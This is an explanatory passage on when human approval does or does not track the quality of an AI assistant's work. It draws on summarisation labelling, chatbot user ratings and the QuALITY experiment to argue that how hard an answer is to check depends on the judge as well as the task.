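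Approval doesn't always track quality in summarising. In an earlier project that included the same Reddit task, labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers considered the results fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. The text was equally easy to check in both projects, so the improvement probably came largely from a better shared understanding of what makes a good summary.

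People can misjudge an assistant even when they can see the results of its work. People who had just finished short tasks with a chatbot still overestimated how much time it saved. Bank customers rated a new support agent slightly lower than the old bot, although the new agent resolved more of their conversations. Some may have been rating the news about their bonus rather than the service.

Approval can also track quality on tasks that are usually hard to check. Someone in a hurry will struggle to check an argument about a long story, but when critics of the QuALITY experiment gave the whole story to both the assistant and its reward model, training made the assistant much more accurate. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on the judge as well as the task. A long program belongs higher in the table if it comes with thorough tests, and a short summary belongs lower if the rater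 can't see the source.
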